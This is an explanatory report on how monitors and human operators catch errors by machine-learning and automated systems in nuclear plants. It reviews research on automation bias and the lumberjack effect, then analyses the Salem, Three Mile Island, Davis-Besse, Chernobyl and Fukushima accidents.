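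Developers can train a second model as a monitor to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but it depends on the same kind of data as the first. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* describes methods that generate artificial outliers for training, so people don't have to collect and label real ones. An accident may still look unlike any of these outliers. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such monitors for now. Engineers could instead allow the first model to run only on inputs they have tested, but would lose much of the benefit of a model that can handle new cases.

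A health monitor checks a model for signs of uncertainty. It may use a confidence value the model was trained to produce, the strength of the output signal, or the stability of the output when the input changes slightly. These measures usually depend on the model being checked. A model that wrongly classifies a leak as a sensor fault may do so with high confidence and give the same answer for every similar input. A confidence value of 0.97 does not mean the output has a 97% chance of being correct, and Adelard warns against using such values in reliability calculations.

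A behaviour monitor checks the output against fixed limits. If a model adjusts a valve, conventional software can stop it from opening the valve beyond a set position. This is the easiest of the three to verify, because engineers can test the limit without understanding the model. They still have to show that every position within the limit is safe in every plant state where the model will run, which becomes difficult when several valves affect each other. Narrow limits make this easier but leave the model less room to improve on a conventional controller. Staying within the limits also doesn't make the output useful, since, as Adelard observes, a random number generator could meet them too.

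A behaviour monitor is of little help with an anomaly detector because the detector's only two outputs, "normal" and "anomaly", are always within limits. Catching a wrong "normal" requires separate evidence about the plant, such as the water balance or an operator's own comparison of the channels.

Fixed limits suit a model with a narrow task. Bye describes a machine-learning controller for the level in a tank, which its developers tested for the chemical industry because a standard controller could not control it. For a nuclear plant, he would restrict the controller's inputs and outputs so that engineers could test it for its intended use, and rely on separate safety systems if it failed. The plant's safety would then depend on those systems, and an error in the model would mainly reduce efficiency or cause an unnecessary shutdown.

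## How well operators catch automation errors

When a leak detector wrongly shows "normal", an operator who compares the channels or works out the water balance may still find the leak. How much safety this adds depends on how often people miss the machine's errors. Researchers have studied this for decades, mostly with students, pilots and doctors, and they disagree about how far the results apply to reactor crews.

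### The arithmetic of two checks

A wrong decision takes effect only if the machine makes it and the person lets it through:

P(both fail) = P(machine wrong) × P(person misses it, given that the machine is wrong)

The condition at the end matters because the operator and the automated system often rely on the same readings. All inputs in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Machine wrong | Person misses the error | Both fail |
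|---|---|---|---|
| The person has separate evidence | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One false sensor misleads both | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 | 9 in 10,000 |
| A false sensor causes a fifth of the machine's errors | 1 in 1,000 | 26 in 100 | 2.6 in 10,000 |
| A better machine makes the person less attentive | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10 | 0.5 in 10,000 |

An operator whose evidence is separate from the machine's stops nine out of ten of its errors. When a false sensor reading misleads both, the operator stops only one in ten, and a colleague looking at the same display would catch few of the rest. Shared causes can therefore account for most of the errors that get through, even when they are fairly uncommon. If false sensor readings cause a fifth of the machine's errors, they account for about 70% of those the operator misses.

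Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in the Idaho National Laboratory report *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, concluded from the human factors literature that operators are less likely to recognise automation's failures the more reliable it is. The example of the better machine reflects this finding: the machine becomes ten times as reliable, but the operator misses half of its errors instead of a tenth, so the chance that both fail is only halved. The better machine is still worth having, since the operator would have to miss every error to cancel the gain. But an owner who assumed the operator would perform as before would overestimate the improvement by a factor of five.

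### When most overrides are wrong

People also override machines that are right. In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets one wrong, and a reviewer catches 90% of errors but wrongly overrides 1% of correct decisions. On average, the reviewer makes 0.9 correct overrides and about 100 wrong ones, so fewer than 1 override in 100 is correct. The share of wrong final decisions rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

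Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When errors are rare, even a small rate of wrongly overriding correct decisions produces far more bad overrides than good ones. If the machine were wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewer would make 9 good overrides for every 100 bad ones. If it were wrong once in 10,000, good and bad overrides would balance only if the reviewer wrongly overrode about 1 in 11,000 correct decisions.

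This count gives all overrides equal weight, although starting an unneeded action usually does much less harm than blocking a needed one. The ratio of good to bad overrides also improves if the reviewer has to confirm a suspicion on a separate instrument. If that instrument supports 1% of the bad overrides and 90% of the good ones, about 0.8 good overrides remain for every bad one. However, the fastest accidents leave no time for this check.

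### Why people miss a machine's errors

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) attributes two kinds of error to automation bias. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an operator might skip the water balance because the leak detector shows no alarm. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the machine despite evidence against it. An operator might accept a display's diagnosis of a faulty feedwater sensor even though other readings point to a leak.

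The terms are not standard across the field. Oxstrand and colleagues use "error of commission" for an operator interfering with automation that is working properly, which is the bad override in the calculation above. It is one of seven ways they expect people and automation to fail together. Others include not using automation when it would help, giving it wrong input and failing to act on its correct information. Training crews only to distrust automation would make some of these failures more likely.

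Complacency is a decline in monitoring after a machine has worked well for a long time. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, an operator has a 61% chance of seeing 500 correct outputs in a row, and each one makes checking seem like a waste of effort. Stein points out that an aid with 95% accuracy may do the most damage after its users learn they rarely need to check it.

Situation awareness means noticing what is happening in the plant, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. An operator who has lost it may look at the right display and still not realise that the machine's output doesn't match what is happening in the plant. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes a related condition in which people working with highly automated systems become less attentive. An operator who does notice an error must then take over, and the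 loss of practice that Bainbridge described makes this harder.

Complacency and loss of situation awareness overlap, but a complacent operator needs a reason to check the automation, while one who has lost situation awareness needs a better understanding of the plant's state.

Working in a crew may help less than expected. Stein cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. One explanation is that each member assumes someone else has checked. If so, two operators who each miss 1 error in 10 would together miss more than 1 in 100. The same research found that people who felt personally accountable were less likely to miss unflagged problems or follow wrong automated advice. Merely having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect.

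People are also poor at predicting how they will behave. In cockpit simulations by Mosier and colleagues (1998, also cited by Stein), some pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not. Interviews with reactor operators about how they would treat an AI system's advice are therefore weak evidence of what they would do.

### Eighteen experiments and the lumberjack effect

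The main evidence that more automation makes people worse at coping with its failures is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this result the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher when the machine does more of a task or takes over its later stages. The stages are collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Because the experiments measured performance in different ways, the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranks followed the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means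 it showed no consistent trend.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

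The pattern was strongest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In these experiments the correlation was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after it failed. Those numbers come from at most six experiments, so they are less certain than they look. The researchers suggested that people keep a better grasp of a situation when they choose the actions themselves. If that is right, an AI system that reports a possible leak is less of a problem for the operator than one that recommends which valve to close.

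The correlations can't supply the missing number in the two-check calculation, because the ranks show only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was. The "breakdown" was also complete, and participants then had to do the task by hand. This tests how well people take over from a machine that has obviously stopped, not how often they notice that a running machine has given a wrong answer. Where an experiment recorded failures to notice, the meta-analysis counted them as signs of poor situation awareness.

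The participants were another limitation. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found an effect. While the automation worked, performance improved with more automation in one experiment, got worse in another and showed no trend in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may predict how people perform simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but they object to designers using it for complex work.

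None of the 18 experiments let participants experience automation failures beforehand, whereas reactor crews regularly practise equipment failures on simulators.

### Licensed crews and a valve that did not close

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, which opens valves when the pressure gets too high. They worked by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the meta-analysis predicts. More automation did not reduce workload or worsen the crews' performance when something failed.

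A 2018 presentation by Jamieson and Skraaning gives statistics for what appears to be the same experiment, which they date to 2002. The rise in situation awareness was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The operators' own ratings showed a clearer effect in the other direction. They reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures with more automation, as the lumberjack effect would predict.

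Wickens and colleagues, some of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis, replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their main objection is that the automation never failed. A valve in the relief system did not close, but the procedure system kept working. It would be unsurprising if a working aid helped a crew deal with a broken valve.

They also criticised how the experiment measured situation awareness. Operators answered questions about how important various readings were, but not about what the readings showed. An operator can know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference in performance. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefits of automation in normal conditions with its drawbacks after a failure. In the critics' view, Jamieson and Skraaning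 gave too little weight to the operators' ratings, which bore most directly on the question.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion, cautioning designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work is lacking. They had already defended two of the disputed points in a 2018 presentation. Their measure of situation awareness had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment in the same laboratory. Other experiments there had used very similar methods and found the expected effects, which suggests that the methods were sensitive enough.

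Each side correctly identifies a weakness in the other's evidence. Results from students doing simple tasks are a poor basis for predicting how licensed crews will perform. An experiment in which the automation worked throughout can't show how often crews notice automation errors. The experiment does suggest that a crew using automated procedures can stay alert to faults in the plant itself, which matters for operators whose software is reliable.

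Two more experiments in the 2018 presentation support the sceptics, though neither is strong evidence. In the first, from 2002, participants at the French utility EDF worked more efficiently with automated procedures, and automation did not affect situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. Most were engineers without an operator's licence, and they all worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

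In a 2009 experiment, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases in which operators had lost track of the process, compared with 127 in which they were in the loop. After process experts examined the 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur. But the experiment also varied the displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, so it is hard to attribute any result to the automation alone.

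Researchers still use the lumberjack effect despite the dispute. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) takes it as a starting point and notes that operators who take back control after a failure can be slower or less accurate than if they had worked without automation from the start.

### Showing crews what the automation is doing

If operators miss errors because they can't see what the automation is doing, better displays should help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested this in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, using three full-scope simulator experiments with licensed crews. They call a display transparent if it directly shows the automation's responsibilities, goals and activities.

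In the first two experiments, the plant's local automation was made visible, including its controllers, interlocks and protections, and crews performed better, as the transparency principle predicts. In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore warn against assuming that transparency works for automation that acts as an agent.

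The difference may lie in what a display can show. A controller that holds a water level has one target and one valve, so an operator can compare the two at a glance. Automation that works through a procedure makes a series of decisions that each depend on earlier ones, and following them takes almost as much attention as doing the work. This explanation is a conjecture, because the third experiment differed from the others in both the automation and the displays. AI agents are more like the automation in the third experiment than in the first two, so designers can't assume that a crew with a good display will catch an agent's errors.

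### A crew with false indicators

A pilot study, *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019), came closer to the case where a false sensor reading misleads both the machine and the operator. It examined how a cyber-attack on the displays would affect operators. Two operators, one acting as supervisor, worked in a full-scope simulator at Idaho National Laboratory for three days.

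The researchers used two faults that drain coolant from the reactor. In one, a pair of normally closed valves opened over 20 seconds and let high-pressure coolant into a system not built for that pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as happened at Three Mile Island. The crew faced each fault once with accurate indicators and twice with indicators that falsely showed normal conditions. Unrelated faults in between made the sequence harder to predict.

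The core had enough cooling in every run, and the false indicators made no significant difference to the operators' self-reported workload or performance. In several scenarios the operators noticed that something was wrong with the indicators, and after one they joked that it could be a cyber-attack. They relied on alarms and other readings and followed the written procedures. They explained that their job is to make the plant safe first and diagnose the problem later.

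These results are encouraging but provide little evidence of how often crews would fail. The crew succeeded in all four runs with false indicators. By the formula for failure-free tests given earlier, a crew that failed half the time would still have about a 6% chance of doing that. Four successes are therefore compatible with almost any failure rate up to about 50%. The runs were also not independent trials, because the same crew did them all.

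The plant's automatic safety systems also acted during the scenarios, so the result depended on both the crew and the equipment. Other conditions were less favourable than in a real control room. Adams and colleagues note that a normal shift has at least three operators, that some alarm panels were missing and that the crew had trouble finding the right controls at first. After the first day of trials, the operators stopped trying to diagnose the faults and simply followed the procedures.

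Symptom-based procedures are a strength of nuclear practice because they can lead a crew to the right action even if the crew has accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of the cause. They offer less protection when the false reading is of a symptom that the procedure is based on.

### Figures from medicine

Medicine has produced the largest body of controlled research on automation bias in decision aids. Stein collects several results, all about clinicians who received computer advice.

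| Original study, as cited by Stein | What happened |
|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues (2023), a randomised study across 13 US states | Accurate AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points |
| Tsai and colleagues (2003), on reading electrocardiograms | Trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the researchers made the computer's readings wrong |
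| Goh and colleagues (2025), on patients with chest pain | With help from the language model GPT-4, doctors' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another |
| Three publications on decision aids (1999, 2005 and 2012) | In 6% to 11% of cases, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting the aid |

The trainees in the electrocardiogram study made errors of commission in Stein's sense. They lost a net 9 of every 57 correct answers, or about one in six, although they had the tracing in front of them and could often have read it correctly without help.

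In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI lowered accuracy by 9.1 points even when it explained its output. The improvement over biased AI without explanations was not statistically significant. These results agree with the RegLab participants' conclusion about explainability.

Stein describes the harm from biased AI, an 11.3-point loss in accuracy, as more than three times the benefit of accurate AI. That is true of the smaller benefit, 2.9 points, but the harm is only about 2.6 times the larger one. Using the smaller benefit, the AI improves average accuracy as long as it is biased in fewer than about one case in five. Average accuracy is a poor guide for a reactor, though, because many slightly better routine decisions do not make up for one missed accident.

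The medical results apply best to AI that suggests the cause of an abnormal reading. An operator who sees "feedwater sensor fault, 97%" is much like a doctor who sees a suggested diagnosis, because both have other evidence and enough training to use it. Stein reports that experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices but not immune to it, so licensed operators may still be affected.

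The percentages do not carry over to reactor crews. Clinicians in these studies usually judged a single case, often a written one, and the researchers had decided how often the computer would be wrong. A reactor crew works on one continuously changing plant, and several people look at its instruments. A wrong suggestion is less dangerous in the first minutes of an accident, when the crew can rely on automatic protection and procedures that don't require a diagnosis. It becomes more dangerous if the operators have to diagnose the accident, as with a steam generator tube rupture.

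The medical studies also concern advice that a clinician could see and question. Many of the AI systems proposed for nuclear plants would instead cause harm by failing to raise an alarm, and studies of wrong advice do not measure how often people notice a missing alarm.

### Raising and measuring the catch rate

Practice with failures seems to work better than warnings about them. Stein reports that aviation training reduces automation bias most when trainees face deliberate failures of the automation, although it doesn't eliminate the bias. As a military example of what happens without such practice, he describes how crews of the Patriot air defence system fired on two friendly aircraft in 2003 after the system classified them as threats, killing three people. According to a later analysis, the causes were unwarranted trust in the classification and too little emphasis in training on checking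 it independently.

A plant could apply this in the simulator by making the AI system fail without warning the crew beforehand. Instructors already simulate broken pumps and sensors, but they would also have to simulate a leak detector that shows "normal" during a leak, which few crews would expect.

Oxstrand and colleagues found that operators monitor reliable automation less when they have many other tasks, and are more likely to monitor it when they have a simple way to check it. A display that puts the water balance next to the leak detector's output would provide such a check.

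Another approach is adaptive automation, in which the system takes on more work when the operator is overloaded or performing badly, and hands some back later. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC, found that this generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped operators recognise failures and recover from them. Shifting tasks between the operator and the system can cause confusion, so crews need to know at all times which tasks are theirs.

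Owners can't use any of these measures to determine how many errors a particular crew would catch. To find out, instructors could insert hidden errors into simulator sessions and count how many the crews miss. Stein recommends a similar blind test for people who review safety documents with AI. If crews missed 10 of 100 hidden errors, their true miss rate would probably lie between 5% and 18%. This estimate is precise enough to be useful and takes far fewer trials than showing that the machine is reliable.

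Tests of how well operators catch automation errors are hard to make realistic. Operators become complacent after long experience with a machine that works, but a crew that has just found one hidden error will look for the next. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a test at that rate would need 100,000 decisions to include 100 errors. Instructors therefore have to insert errors much more often, which keeps crews more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary shift. As a result, the measured miss rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

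## Accidents in which operators corrected or defeated automatic protection

Real accidents avoid one weakness of simulator tests, because the crew doesn't know that anyone will later count its errors. In five well-documented events at power reactors, operators either made up for automatic equipment that had failed or interfered with equipment that was working. The crews at Davis-Besse and Fukushima Daiichi did both.

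### Salem 1: two failed trips, one of them unnoticed

Salem 1 is a Westinghouse pressurised water reactor in New Jersey. On 22 February 1983 it had reached 20% power during startup when part of its electrical supply failed. The crew lost a reactor coolant pump, control of the feedwater and the normal lighting, and many alarms sounded at once. As the water level in the steam generators fell, the supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the trip switch and had to refit it before using the switch.

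By then the protection system had also detected the low water level and ordered a trip, but neither trip breaker opened. Both opened only on the manual command, 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, according to a letter from the NRC to Senator Joseph Biden. The crew had spent 20 to 30 seconds assessing the electrical fault, and its decision coincided with the automatic signal by chance and was not a response to the failed trip.

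Nobody noticed at the time that the automatic trip had failed. Staff checked a computer printout for the order of events but not for the intervals between them. A manager approved a restart the next day.

On 25 February, at 12% power, the water level in a steam generator again fell too low and both breakers again failed to open. This time operators tripped the reactor after 25 seconds, according to NRC's analysis of both events, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. Alarms and status lights showed that the protection system had generated a trip signal. The operators neither understood nor trusted these indications, so they worked out from other readings that the reactor needed to trip. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) records that they took about 30 minutes to recognise that the protection system had failed. On 26 February, questions from NRC inspectors led the owner to re-examine the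 printout and discover the earlier failure.

The operators had some reason for their distrust. Later tests showed that a very brief signal could set off the trip alarm without lasting long enough to open the breakers, even when the system was working as designed.

The automatic signal went only to each breaker's undervoltage device, which released a latch when it lost power. The manual command worked because it also operated a shunt device, which opened the breaker when it received power. Wear and poor lubrication had made the latches stick. Technicians had serviced them in January, after a similar failure at Salem 2, but the work order wrongly classed the job as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review. Both breakers then worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

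Low power made the failures less dangerous. The NRC calculated that if a reactor at full power lost all its feedwater, a manual trip within 30 seconds would prevent any appreciable heating. After about a minute and a half, the pressure could pass 3,200 pounds per square inch (221 bar), at which point valves needed for emergency cooling might deform. The crew's 25-second response would have been fast enough for that accident, but too slow for the 20-second alarm in the earlier example.

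The NRC's analysis put the chance of core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 for each of the two events, assuming that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. Without a manual trip, the same calculation gives 2.3 in 100. The tenfold difference comes from the assumed failure rate, not from measurements of how well crews perform.

NRC's *Issue 75* records that the agency then required plants built by Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox to connect the automatic signal to the shunt device as well. This gave the automatic system the diversity that previously only the manual switch had provided.

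A manual trip can also fail if it depends on the same faulty equipment as the automatic one. When operators pressed the trip buttons at Browns Ferry 3 in June 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods stayed partly withdrawn, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. After a second attempt six minutes later, 59 were still partly withdrawn. Water had collected in the pipes that take in what the moving rods displace, and manual and automatic trips both rely on those pipes.

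### Three Mile Island 2: too little water, and a gauge that showed too much

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island 2, a Babcock & Wilcox reactor in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor coolant rose, a relief valve on top of the pressuriser opened, and the reactor tripped automatically within about ten seconds. The pressure then fell and the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. Emergency feedwater pumps had started as designed, but closed valves stopped their water from reaching the steam generators for eight minutes.

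A light in the control room went out when the relief valve received the command to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve might have alerted them to their mistake, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and they were used to high readings there.

After about two minutes, the low pressure started the emergency injection pumps, which delivered roughly 3,800 litres a minute. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor and relied on the level in the pressuriser, which was rising. A rising level normally meant that the system was filling, but with a leak at the top of the pressuriser and steam forming elsewhere, the pressuriser could fill while the reactor lost water.

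The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would lose control of the pressure without a cushion of steam. About two and a half minutes after injection began, they stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 380 litres a minute. The open valve was releasing about 830 litres a minute, more than twice as much as the reactor was gaining. As steam filled the system, the main circulation pumps began to shake, and the crew switched off the last of them after about 100 minutes. Water stopped flowing through the core, and the upper part of the core soon boiled dry.

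The crew closed a second valve behind the relief valve after 2 hours and 22 minutes. Accounts usually credit the suggestion to a supervisor who had just arrived. About half the core melted, but the containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material.

The automatic injection was correct and would probably have prevented the damage if the crew had left it running. The operators correctly applied the rule they knew, but the reading they relied on no longer indicated what they had been trained to infer from it.

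### Davis-Besse: a wrong button and a run through the plant

Davis-Besse in Ohio has the same type of reactor as Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the night of 9 June 1985 from interviews and computer records.

At 1:35 a.m. one of the two main feedwater pumps stopped. Thirty seconds later the reactor tripped automatically on high pressure. Valves in the main steam lines then closed unnecessarily, cutting off the steam that drove the second pump. The plant lost main feedwater at about 1:40, before anyone had made a mistake.

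An operator saw the water level falling in both steam generators and knew that the automatic system would soon start the auxiliary feedwater pumps. He had learned to manually start any equipment that was about to start automatically, and his supervisor gave him permission to do so. The buttons were on a back panel, in five identical pairs at about knee height. At 1:41:08 he pressed the pair for low steam pressure instead of the pair for low water level. The equipment responded as if both steam generators had a broken steam pipe, and closed the valves that would have let the auxiliary feedwater in.

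One of the two automatic channels had detected the low level four seconds before the operator's command, and the other detected it five seconds after the command, so the operator could have saved only about five seconds.

The supervisor found the error and corrected it at 1:42:00, after 52 seconds. By then both auxiliary pumps had shut down automatically because their turbines were running too fast. The two valves failed to reopen, and the control room buttons had no effect on them. The NRC's investigators concluded that the wrong command would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had worked properly.

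By 1:44 nothing in the control room could restore feedwater, and the remaining work was out in the plant:

- Two equipment operators ran down three levels to the auxiliary pumps, behind a padlocked hatch. Neither had restarted such a pump before, and both believed they had opened steam valves that were still shut. A more experienced colleague finished the job with a valve wrench.
- Two others opened the stuck water valves by hand, which took them about three and a half minutes.
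- The assistant supervisor prepared a separate electric pump. This meant opening four valves and fitting fuses, at four different places. Other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes to walk through the procedure, and he took about four.

The electric pump delivered water at 1:51:30, and the auxiliary pumps followed within about three minutes. The steam generators had been without feedwater for nearly 12 minutes and had essentially boiled dry. The reactor coolant had warmed by about 2°C a minute, to a peak of 311°C, but the core was undamaged.

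The crew could also have cooled the reactor by "feed and bleed", pumping water straight into the reactor and letting it out through the relief valve. The procedure required this once both steam generators were dry, which they were by 1:48:51 at the latest. The operators couldn't tell that they were dry. The water level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, which made the 8-inch limit hard to read, and the computer display meant to show this information was out of order. The supervisor knew he might need feed and bleed, but he waited for the pumps because feed and bleed would release radioactive water into the containment building and shut the plant for days. The crew restored feedwater less than three minutes after the second steam generator met the dryness criterion, so the delay did no harm, though it might have if the men at the pumps had failed.

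During the recovery, the relief valve stuck open and the operator's indicator showed only that it had been commanded to close, as at Three Mile Island. Since 1979 the plant had installed an acoustic monitor that could detect flow through the valve, but he didn't look at it. He saw the pressure falling and misjudged why, but this time he took a safe action, closing the block valve as a precaution 24 seconds after the relief valve had opened.

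### Chernobyl 4: blocked signals and a trip that may have raised the power

The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, used graphite to slow its neutrons and water to cool its fuel. The water also absorbed some neutrons. Where it boiled, more neutrons remained to split uranium, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* explained in August 1986. An increase in steam could therefore raise the reactor's power, which in turn produced more steam.

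On the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could keep cooling pumps running until diesel generators took over. They had disconnected the emergency core cooling system the previous afternoon. As they reduced the reactor's power for the test, it fell almost to zero. They brought it back to only 200 MW of heat by withdrawing more control rods, although the test plan called for at least 700 MW. They also blocked the signal that would have tripped the reactor when the turbines stopped, so that they could repeat the test if necessary.

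The operators were supposed to keep a reserve of control rods in the core equivalent to at least 15 fully inserted rods. Calculations made after the accident put the reserve at eight. According to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, the operators could not have known this at the time because the plant's computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the reserve.

The test began at 1:23:04. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the trip button, and signals that the power was rising too fast followed three seconds later. The operating log records severe shocks and control rods that had stopped moving. Explosions destroyed the reactor.

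Pressing the trip button could add to the danger because of how the control rods were built. Each rod had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a rod entered the core from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the lower part of the core, which could raise the power there for a few seconds. The rods took almost 20 seconds to go all the way in. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, the final surge may have started with boiling caused by slower pumps and warmer feedwater, or the rods may have triggered it.

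How much the blocked trip signal contributed to the Chernobyl accident depends on whether boiling or the control rods caused the power surge. If operators had not blocked the signal, the reactor would have tripped when the turbine valves closed, 36 seconds before anyone pressed the emergency shutdown button. An earlier trip might have helped if boiling caused the surge, but if the rods caused it, the same rods would have entered a core in nearly the same state. The disconnected emergency cooling probably made no difference in either case, because it could not have stopped a power surge that lasted seconds.

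The operators contributed to the accident by continuing the test at a power well below the planned level, with too few rods in the core and a trip signal blocked. The designers also contributed, because they had built a reactor in which the reaction could speed up when the water boiled, inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reaction instead of slowing it, and a low rod reserve did not trigger an automatic trip. The operating documents did not explain that the reserve determined whether a trip would work safely.

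Official explanations of the Chernobyl accident shifted from the operators' violations towards the reactor's design. The Soviet account of August 1986 acknowledged design flaws but said that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned them into a disaster. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its first report on this account, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The group's revised report, IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), kept the first report's general conclusions but drew on newer information and gave the design much more weight.

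Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the Chernobyl test and later went to prison for his part in the accident, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the outcome would have been the same if the staff had cancelled the test at the last moment. He also wrote that operators had seen signals of rising power after earlier emergency shutdowns and dismissed them as false because nobody could explain them. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but a 1983 test at another RBMK plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, supports his account of an existing hazard. It showed that inserting the control rods could initially raise power.

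### Fukushima Daiichi 1: a cooling system nobody could see

When the earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three reactors operating at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. Unit 1, an old boiling-water reactor, had two isolation condensers, in which steam from the reactor passes through tubes in a tank of water, condenses and returns by gravity. The condensers work without pumps, but their valves need electricity to move.

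Both condensers started automatically at 14:52, six minutes after the earthquake. The reactor cooled quickly, and the procedure allowed a drop of no more than 55°C an hour, so the operators closed valves at about 15:03 to stop the condensers. They then turned one condenser on and off to control the pressure. They still had working instruments, and this was the planned way to run the system.

The tsunami flooded the plant about half an hour later. It disabled the diesel generators and then the batteries, and the control room lost its lights and instruments. The crew had just closed the valve that controlled the condenser. When the circuit that detected broken condenser pipes lost power, it responded as if a pipe had broken and signaled the isolation valves to close. Designers had chosen this response as the safe one because it would stop radioactive steam from escaping through a broken pipe,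 but here it cut off cooling.

With the panel dark, the operators could not tell which valves were open. They had never run the condensers in a real emergency, so they had little experience judging from outside signs, such as steam leaving the building, whether the system was working.

At about 18:18 some indicator lights came back and showed that two valves were closed. The operators opened them and saw steam above the building, but it soon stopped. They feared that the tank had run out of water and that its tubes might break, so after about seven minutes they closed one valve again. An inspection months later found the tank about two-thirds full. Managers in the plant's emergency centre did not learn of the closure, and for hours they continued to believe that the condenser was cooling the reactor.

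At about 21:20 a restored gauge wrongly showed the water 20 cm above the top of the fuel. It compared the reactor's water level with a column of water beside the reactor, and heat had boiled part of that column away. Later calculations indicate that the core was already damaged by then. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded in the building the next afternoon.

It is uncertain how much the crew could have changed the outcome. Leaving a condenser valve open before the tsunami might have preserved some cooling, but only if the isolation valves inside the containment building had not closed far enough to block the flow. By 18:18 the water had probably fallen to around the top of the fuel. But if the operators had recognised earlier that the reactor had no cooling, staff could have started looking for another source of water sooner.

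### Adding protection, removing it, and knowing the plant

The following table separates the main actions, since one crew could do both.

| Action | Effect on protection | The operators' picture of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Salem, both manual trips | Added | True of the reactor, but they did not know that the automatic trip had failed |
| Three Mile Island, cutting the injection | Removed | False: they thought there was too much water |
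| Davis-Besse, pressing the wrong buttons | Removed by mistake | True of the falling water, but not of what the buttons had done |
| Davis-Besse, restoring feedwater | Added | Mostly true, though they did not know the steam generators were dry |
| Chernobyl, blocking the turbine trip | Removed | False: they did not know how unstable the reactor was |
| Chernobyl, pressing the trip button | Meant to add, but may have raised the power | False |
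| Fukushima, stopping the condensers before the tsunami | Removed, as the procedure allowed | True |
| Fukushima, closing the valve again that evening | Removed | False: they thought the tank might be empty |

At Salem and Davis-Besse, operators could add protection without fully understanding what had gone wrong. The Salem crew needed to know only that the reactor should be shut down. The Three Mile Island crew could not have cut the injection safely without knowing where the water was. This fits the rule that makes protection easier to start than to stop.

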